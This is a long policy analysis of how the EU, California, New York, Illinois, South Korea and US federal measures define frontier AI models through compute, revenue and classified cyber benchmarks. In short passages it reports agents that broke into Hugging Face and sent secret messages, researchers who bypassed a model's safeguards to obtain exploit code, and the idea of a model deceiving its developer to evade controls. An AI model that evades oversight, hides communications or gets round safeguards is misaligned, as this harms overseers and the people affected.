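| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Secure the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

A company that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary model only has to document its changes and the new training data. If the original was in the upper tier, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too, and the company takes on the full set of duties.

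To count as open-source here, a model's weights, architecture and usage information must be public, and anyone must be free to use, change and share the model without paying. A license doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires large companies to seek separate permission, as Meta's Llama license does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer also loses the exemptions if people can use the model only on the developer's own website, alongside paid advertisements. Developers may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

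Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the AI Office and the member states have approved. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, complaining that parts of it went beyond the Act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies that don't sign must explain how they comply by other means, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, which only official technical standards could do. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

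The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market, which could cost the provider far more than the fine.

### Changing the numbers

The Commission can change the numbers in its guidelines far more easily than those in the Act:

| Number | Where it appears | How the Commission can change it |
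|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models | Guidelines | By revising the guidelines |
| One-third of the original compute | Guidelines | By revising the guidelines |
| 10^25 FLOP for presumed high-impact capabilities | Article 51 | By delegated act |
| 10,000 business users | Annex XIII | By delegated act |

A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission has a legal duty to update the 10^25 threshold when necessary, as Pinsent Masons notes. Article 51 gives two examples of developments that might require an update, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. These can justify moving the threshold in opposite directions, and the Act doesn't specify which should prevail.

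The governments that have pressed for a change want a higher threshold. France asked for an update in January 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were arguing that a higher threshold would ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*).

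In February 2026, the Commission's internal priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but put work on the systemic-risk criteria lower on the list, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months and wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in September.

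Supporters of a higher threshold have a good argument from the Act's wording, since a threshold that dozens of models exceed is too low if "high-impact" means matching the most advanced models. But some models that a higher threshold would remove from the upper tier could still help someone build a weapon, and the Commission would have to designate them one at a time to keep them there.

Other critics think the Act's approach misses too much. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk is a flexible label that makes uncertainty about these models part of the law without resolving it. According to Ansari, Carey also objects that the Act leaves private companies to work out much of what the risks are. Ansari considers Erben and colleagues' work the most detailed technical defense of the threshold. It includes a method for measuring and updating the threshold but covers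 only training, not inference.

In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers a compute threshold the most suitable option for now. It says it will keep looking for measures that small companies could apply fairly easily, and may later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. For the upper tier, the Act already lets the Commission add benchmarks by delegated act. Until it does, a provider that wants to show its model is not among the most advanced has no official list of tests to use.

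### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments did not change the 10^25 threshold, and most of them concern other parts of the Act. They delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 12 to 16 months and added two bans that took effect on December 2, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

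The main change for general-purpose AI is who supervises the products built on a model. The AI Office already had sole responsibility for a system when one provider made both the system and its model. According to a European Parliament summary, it now also has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, when two companies in the same corporate group made them. If one Google subsidiary trains a model and another sells a chatbot based on it, the AI Office will usually supervise both. If an unrelated startup builds a chatbot on the same model, a national regulator will generally supervise the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises Google for the model.

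### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines began on August 2, 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so Mätzler deals with the requests directly.

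The extra questions show that the AI Office already treats some companies as providers of upper-tier models. Those companies presumably notified the office, since the leading developers' newest models are almost certainly above 10^25. As of early December, there was no public record that the Commission had designated a model or that a provider had contested the presumption. The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on such challenges since August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

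The breach at Hugging Face in July tested the system before fines were available. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Providers must report serious incidents, which the AI Office says include cyberattacks related to a model or its hardware and the escape of a model's parameters. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research before release. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that the reporting duty did not apply, although the Commission considers a model's life to start with its main pretraining run.

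On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission could not yet fully enforce the Act against older models. Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so some models that led the field when the Act came into force have not yet had to meet its requirements.

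## Frontier models and frontier developers in California, New York and South Korea

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. South Korea also uses 10^26, which is ten times the EU's compute threshold. The three states also look at the developer's revenue, while South Korea considers the technology and its risks. The states impose much lighter duties than the EU, which can recall a model or fine its provider 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

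### SB 1047 and the $100 million test

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), critics expected computing to get cheaper, which would bring much smaller developers above the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Legislators therefore added a second condition, that the training compute had to cost at least $100 million.

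This condition would have raised the compute threshold automatically as prices fell. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, roughly an H100 at 40 percent utilization, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so a model just above 10^26 would meet both conditions. If the rent fell to $1, the same run would cost $69 million, and the bill would not apply until a developer had used about 1.4×10^26 operations. The condition would have kept small developers exempt, but it would also have exempted a dangerous model trained with less compute than the new threshold.

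When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether to regulate by a model's cost and number of computations or by "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which kept the computation threshold and dropped the cost threshold. Developers' obligations changed more than the thresholds did. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the attorney general could have sued them for damages. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish how they manage their risks and to follow what they publish.

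Cost was the weaker half of the old test, as DeepSeek's cheap V3 model soon showed. A company may train on its own chips or get a discount from a partner, so its actual bill is a poor guide to how much computing it used. New York's first frontier bill used average published cloud prices instead, but it left the developer to calculate the cost and counted only the final training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out discarded work lets developers hide much of their development from oversight.

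SB 53 lists qualities that California wants in any future definition. Companies should be able to tell early and easily whether it covers them, and outsiders should be able to check. Training cost is hard for outsiders to check, and revenue has replaced it as the way to spare small companies.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

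The hypothetical developer used 7×10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 2×10^25 for post-training. SB 53 plainly counts both, and the total of 9×10^25 is below the threshold. If the developer uses another 1.5×10^25 for reinforcement learning six months after release, the total reaches 1.05×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic training text or failed runs. A court could treat the compute used to generate the text as part of "the original training run", but California has not settled the question in writing, as the European Commission has.

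A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it. The duties can therefore begin on the first day of a large training run. A startup that downloads another company's frontier model and fine-tunes it with much less compute is probably not a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule has a similar effect, though it works differently.

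A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory with no sales would count as large if one billionaire controlled both it and a big carmaker. Some duties apply only to large developers:

| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
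|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model, covering such things as intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
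| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them | No | Yes |
| Regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the section on civil penalties covers only large developers. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue a developer of either size. To enforce the other duties against smaller developers, the attorney general might have to rely on a more general law, such as California's ban on unlawful business practices.

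The penalty is also small for the companies it applies to. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million penalty is always less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The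 definition excludes falls in share prices, information that people could get elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

An earlier version of the bill set the number of victims at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Either number matters less than it seems, because the definition of catastrophic risk determines what covered companies must write about, not which companies SB 53 covers. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can penalize a developer for failing to follow its published framework, but not for choosing lenient thresholds.

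The definition also limits which incidents a developer must report. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the breach only if a model had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' secret messages might count as deception, but OpenAI could argue that the safety exercise was such a test. Outsiders may never learn how OpenAI read the rule, because California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

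### The yearly review

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) had urged regular updates. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted the state to be able to replace the metric used for a threshold as well as its value.

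The department can only recommend changes to the threshold, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to make them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can change the threshold on its own. California's process is slower, but it makes it harder for an agency to weaken the threshold under pressure from lobbyists.

The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, so far as that serves SB 53's purposes. The federal government now identifies models using classified cyber tests. If Congress or an agency wrote that approach into law or regulation, the department's instruction to follow it would conflict with its instruction to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify.

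### New York's first text and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 with a wider definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a distilled model could count as a frontier model even if its own training took far less than 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Andrews reported for a privacy professionals' association, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, that pressure from the technology industry also played a part.

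Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) takes most of its definitions word for word from California:

| | First text | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million; or distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training |
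| Company with the full duties | Has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
| Company that buys all rights to a model | Takes over the seller's duties | No duties as a developer unless it has trained a frontier model itself |
| Releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
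| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The distillation clause was narrower than it looks. If a startup had spent $8 million distilling another company's frontier model, the result would also have been a frontier model. But only a "large developer" had duties, and the startup would have been $92 million short of qualifying as one. In practice the clause applied to the small, cheap versions that leading companies make of their own large models. An earlier print of the bill had no $5 million minimum, so even a student's weekend project could have counted as a frontier model, though the student would have had no duties.

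The amendments removed those small versions from the law unless their own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. This weakens the law, because a distilled model can keep much of its parent's ability and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. A regulator could argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the parent model, which would add the parent's training compute to the total, but this argument is weak because distillation normally trains a separate model with its own parameters.

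The change also moved laboratories with rich investors and few customers out of the upper tier. A company that had spent $400 million on training and earned $20 million would have had the full duties under the first text, but now has only the basic ones. But the law now covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations even if they cost less than $100 million to train. It also uses the newer definition of AI, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" instead of "human-defined objectives".

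Hochul complained in her memorandum that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That complaint applies more to the ban on "unreasonable risk" than to the definitions, which were about as precise as the ones that replaced them.

New York's act still differs from California's SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must file a statement of ownership and pay a share of the program's costs. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that it also exempts academic research at the state's universities, which SB 53 does not. A new office in the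 Department of Financial Services can write rules and add reporting requirements, but the act gives it no express power to change the thresholds.

### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, still counted three such states in August. The Illinois law uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, and most of it takes effect in January 2027.

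From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire independent auditors every year to check that they comply (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Early versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also required audits, but both states dropped them. The audits partly fix the weakness of self-reporting, but only for companies that already count as large, so a developer that wrongly put its training compute at 9×10^25 would not have to hire an auditor.

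The same firm says the three laws have become a de facto national standard. That is true of the thresholds, but the states could still give different answers to the open questions about which operations count. If New York's new office counted the operations used to generate synthetic text and California's attorney general did not, a model that used 9×10^25 operations for training and 1.5×10^25 for generating text would be a frontier model in New York but not in California.

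### South Korea's high-performance AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026. The decree sets the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Operators of such systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report on what they have done, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The law's separate "high-impact" category depends on use in areas such as energy, transport and finance. A system can fall into both categories, and its operator would then have two sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

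Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the Korean government believed in January that no model at home or abroad met the high-performance criteria. Compute alone can't explain this, because Epoch AI had already estimated that Grok-3 and Grok 4 were trained with far more than 10^26 FLOP. The decree's criteria also include whether a system uses the most advanced technology of its time, and whether its risks could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Those conditions depend on judgment, and the government could easily have found that one of the best models of early 2026 met them. Its belief that no model qualified suggests that it either reads those conditions strictly or did not accept outside estimates of compute.

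The definition has little practical effect for now. The government promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions. After that, it can fine companies up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order. The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, at a threshold ten times lower, although Korean officials called their own safety duties a world first.

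### Whether to regulate the model or the company

Current frontier rules impose many of the same duties but differ in what they apply to, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Under the American state laws, coverage depends first on the model and then on the company. Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would start with the company.

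Their case depends largely on how quickly models change. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A developer might run hundreds of such models together, and the combined system could be more dangerous than one large model. It is also hard to decide when a modified model counts as new. A company required to report regularly on all of its work would not need to decide this.

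An AI company can create dangers that don't come from any one model, such as by letting a foreign government steal a powerful training method or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its security. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because nothing a drug's maker does after it ships makes it more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject triggers based on dangerous abilities, because companies that would face new duties on finding such abilities would have a reason not to look for them.

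They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This threshold would need fewer updates than one based on compute, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. But their sample wording covers only research that aims, among other things, at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The same comparison with people makes AGI hard to define. It causes fewer problems here, because a court would look at what the company was trying to build, not whether it had succeeded. A company could still argue that it was only building a better customer-service assistant.

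Defenders of model thresholds can reply that the danger lies in the model, which thieves can steal and customers can download. A company's size doesn't affect whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent, and the model remains dangerous if the company goes bankrupt. Training compute at least measures something about the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny.

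Ball and Ramakrishnan respond well to the objection that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. They point out that courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic and that few companies are near the frontier. They acknowledge that they have no good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers, but argue that regulating the leading companies would still be necessary in that case, though not sufficient.

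They also discuss hybrids, and SB 53, which became law two months after their paper, is one. The law covers a company once it trains one model using more than 10^26 operations, but a large developer's duties extend to its security, its internal governance and its own use of its models. This division seems sensible, since it fits to apply a rule about guarding secrets to a company and one about publishing test results to a model. The law's weakness is that it uses revenue to separate large developers from the others it covers.

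### Small laboratories and rich companies

Three invented developers show the effect of each test. The costs use the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour.

| | Efficient laboratory | Well-funded laboratory | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $20 million | $60 billion |
| Yearly AI research spending | $80 million | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| Training compute of its best model | 3×10^25 | 3×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 |
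| Training cost | $42 million | $417 million | $167 million |
| Model's ability | Near the best, partly through distillation from a frontier model | Among the best | Far behind |
| **SB 1047** | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| **RAISE Act, first text** | Frontier model, but no duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| **SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois** | Not covered | Basic duties | Full duties |
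| **South Korea** | Not covered | Possibly covered | Probably not covered |
| **$1 billion research trigger** | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

Current state laws put heavier duties on the retailer than on the well-funded laboratory, although the laboratory's model is far more capable. The retailer can afford those duties, but the state would learn more from the laboratory's risk assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would put the heavier duties on the laboratory instead. A state could also cover the laboratory within its present structure by putting a company in the upper tier if it passed either a revenue test or a spending test.

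The efficient laboratory has no duties under any of the tests in the table. The EU's 10^25 threshold would cover its model if the laboratory sold it in the EU. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

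## Federal security designations and export controls

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea publish their thresholds, so a company can usually work out whether it has to comply. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a review of "covered frontier models," but a classified measurement of hacking ability determines which models qualify.

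### How a model becomes "covered"

The order gave the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models for review.

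| Step | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Agencies measure a model's cyber capabilities and share the assessments with developers "as appropriate" | Which tasks they use, and whether they test the model with its safeguards on |
| Designation | The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials | Whether the director sets only the threshold or also rules on each model |
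| Government access | The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days | What happens if the government finds a problem |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose organizations that get early access | How they choose, and how long this phase lasts |
| Public release | Nothing | When the developer can go ahead |

The order is unclear about who designates a particular model. The NSA director makes "such a determination", which in context most naturally means the choice of threshold. A separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies, without naming an official. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reads the order as giving the director the final decision, and notes that this puts it with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

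The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent but wrote poor attack code would fall below the threshold.

The 30 days run only until a model's release to trusted partners, and the public usually gets the model later, so the total delay can be longer, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A rejected draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

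Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Fenwick reads this as a bar on making the review mandatory, but the clause is narrower. It means only that this section doesn't supply the power, and a later section preserves agencies' authority under other laws. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute anyway, so he gave up very little with this clause. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so if the government kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue over the extra 15 days.

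### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and on time. The official would not describe it, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

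A day later, people briefed at White House meetings described the framework to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). By their account, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

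This description doesn't match the order very well. "National security risks" could include help with a biological weapon, which the cyber benchmark would not measure. "State-of-the-art" is a relative condition, like the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials use the classified threshold to decide if a model poses a national security risk or as a separate test.

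Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a check before release would matter more for an open model than for a closed one. Open models were more likely excluded because the administration favors them and because a voluntary framework is difficult to apply to them.

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework's text, the participants, the terms, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) stresses that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director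 declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The lawsuit may depend on whether the framework is voluntary in practice. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies cannot use the exemption for internal deliberations to withhold the rules they actually apply. The government can reply that a voluntary arrangement isn't a rule, but that argument weakens the more its officials treat the framework as mandatory.

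### Two models named in a letter

Commerce had already restricted two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without waiting for the benchmark. Anthropic released both on June 9, 2026, and they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work.

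On the afternoon of June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off both models from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive could cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never used this export authority to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

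Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reasons. The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

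Anthropic had an interest in playing the report down, but its tests were specific enough for others to repeat. If the results were right, the government restricted a model for something competing products could also do. The decision could still make sense, because officials may have worried less about those particular flaws than about whether the same technique would give access to the rest of the model's abilities, which Anthropic described as stronger than any other model's. The company replied that nobody had found a technique that worked so broadly.

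Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but did not mention any change for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also promised the government early access to future models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for testing.

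A definition based on capability cannot explain this sequence, because the two products had the same underlying model and the one with fewer safeguards came back first. The outcome depended on who could use the model and how well its safeguards held. The European Commission, by contrast, refuses to count safeguards at all when a company argues that its model poses no systemic risk.

The Commerce Department never had to define a class of models. In a June 30 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a license was no longer needed to export "the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Those product names identified the covered models precisely but gave other companies no guidance about their own. The law firm Greenberg Traurig still advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends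 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

Anthropic has since proposed something closer to a general trigger. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. But the proposal doesn't set a total score at which a government should step in, and the companies drafting it make the models it would be used to assess.

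### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On June 26, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but said it was limiting access at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The public got access to the model on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026).

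Neither GPT-5.6 nor Anthropic's models could have been a covered frontier model at the time, because the agencies had until August to set the threshold. The models still went through the order's steps of government review, release to vetted partners, and then public release. By mid-July the administration was also dictating which organizations got early access to the newest models, according to a CNBC report in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases.

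Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disagrees. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner makes the argument at greater length in an earlier article for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, conceding that no single step amounts to licensing but arguing that the steps do together, because every company saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion the day OpenAI announced its limited preview.

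Licensing normally means that the law forbids an activity without permission, an official can grant that permission, and going ahead without it brings a penalty. Anthropic's situation from June 12 to June 30 fits this description, because it needed a license to give foreigners access, and willful violations of US export law carry up to 20 years in prison. OpenAI's situation fits less well. It complied with a request two weeks after a competitor had received an order, but no known law prohibited it from going ahead. For companies that have joined the framework since August, the review is formally voluntary, but Commerce could send any of them a similar letter.

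Conner's description therefore fits the handful of leading developers, for as long as they believe the threat, but not the rest of the industry. Axios's sources said the framework will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Makers of open models are outside it by definition.

A court might have settled part of this, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency action. That leaves mainly constitutional claims. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases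 through a process set out in a statute. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticizes the order from the other side, arguing that its design is sound but that it should have been mandatory. All three proposals would require a statute that defines what it covers.

### Export rules with written definitions

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a short-lived rule requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. The rule exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since keeping a model's weights from a foreign rival achieves little if the rival can download something better. As open models improved, the second exemption would automatically have covered more powerful closed models. But a count of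 operations could not show whether a model qualified, because "less powerful" depends on a comparison of abilities.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* said companies should plan for the rule because enough of it would probably survive the change of government. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The administration promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, but thirteen months later Commerce restricted a model by name.

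Commerce has imposed export controls by letter to a single company before. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that two of its best AI chips needed a license for sale to China, and that October it published general performance thresholds that any chipmaker could check its products against. It has published no equivalent thresholds for AI models since June.

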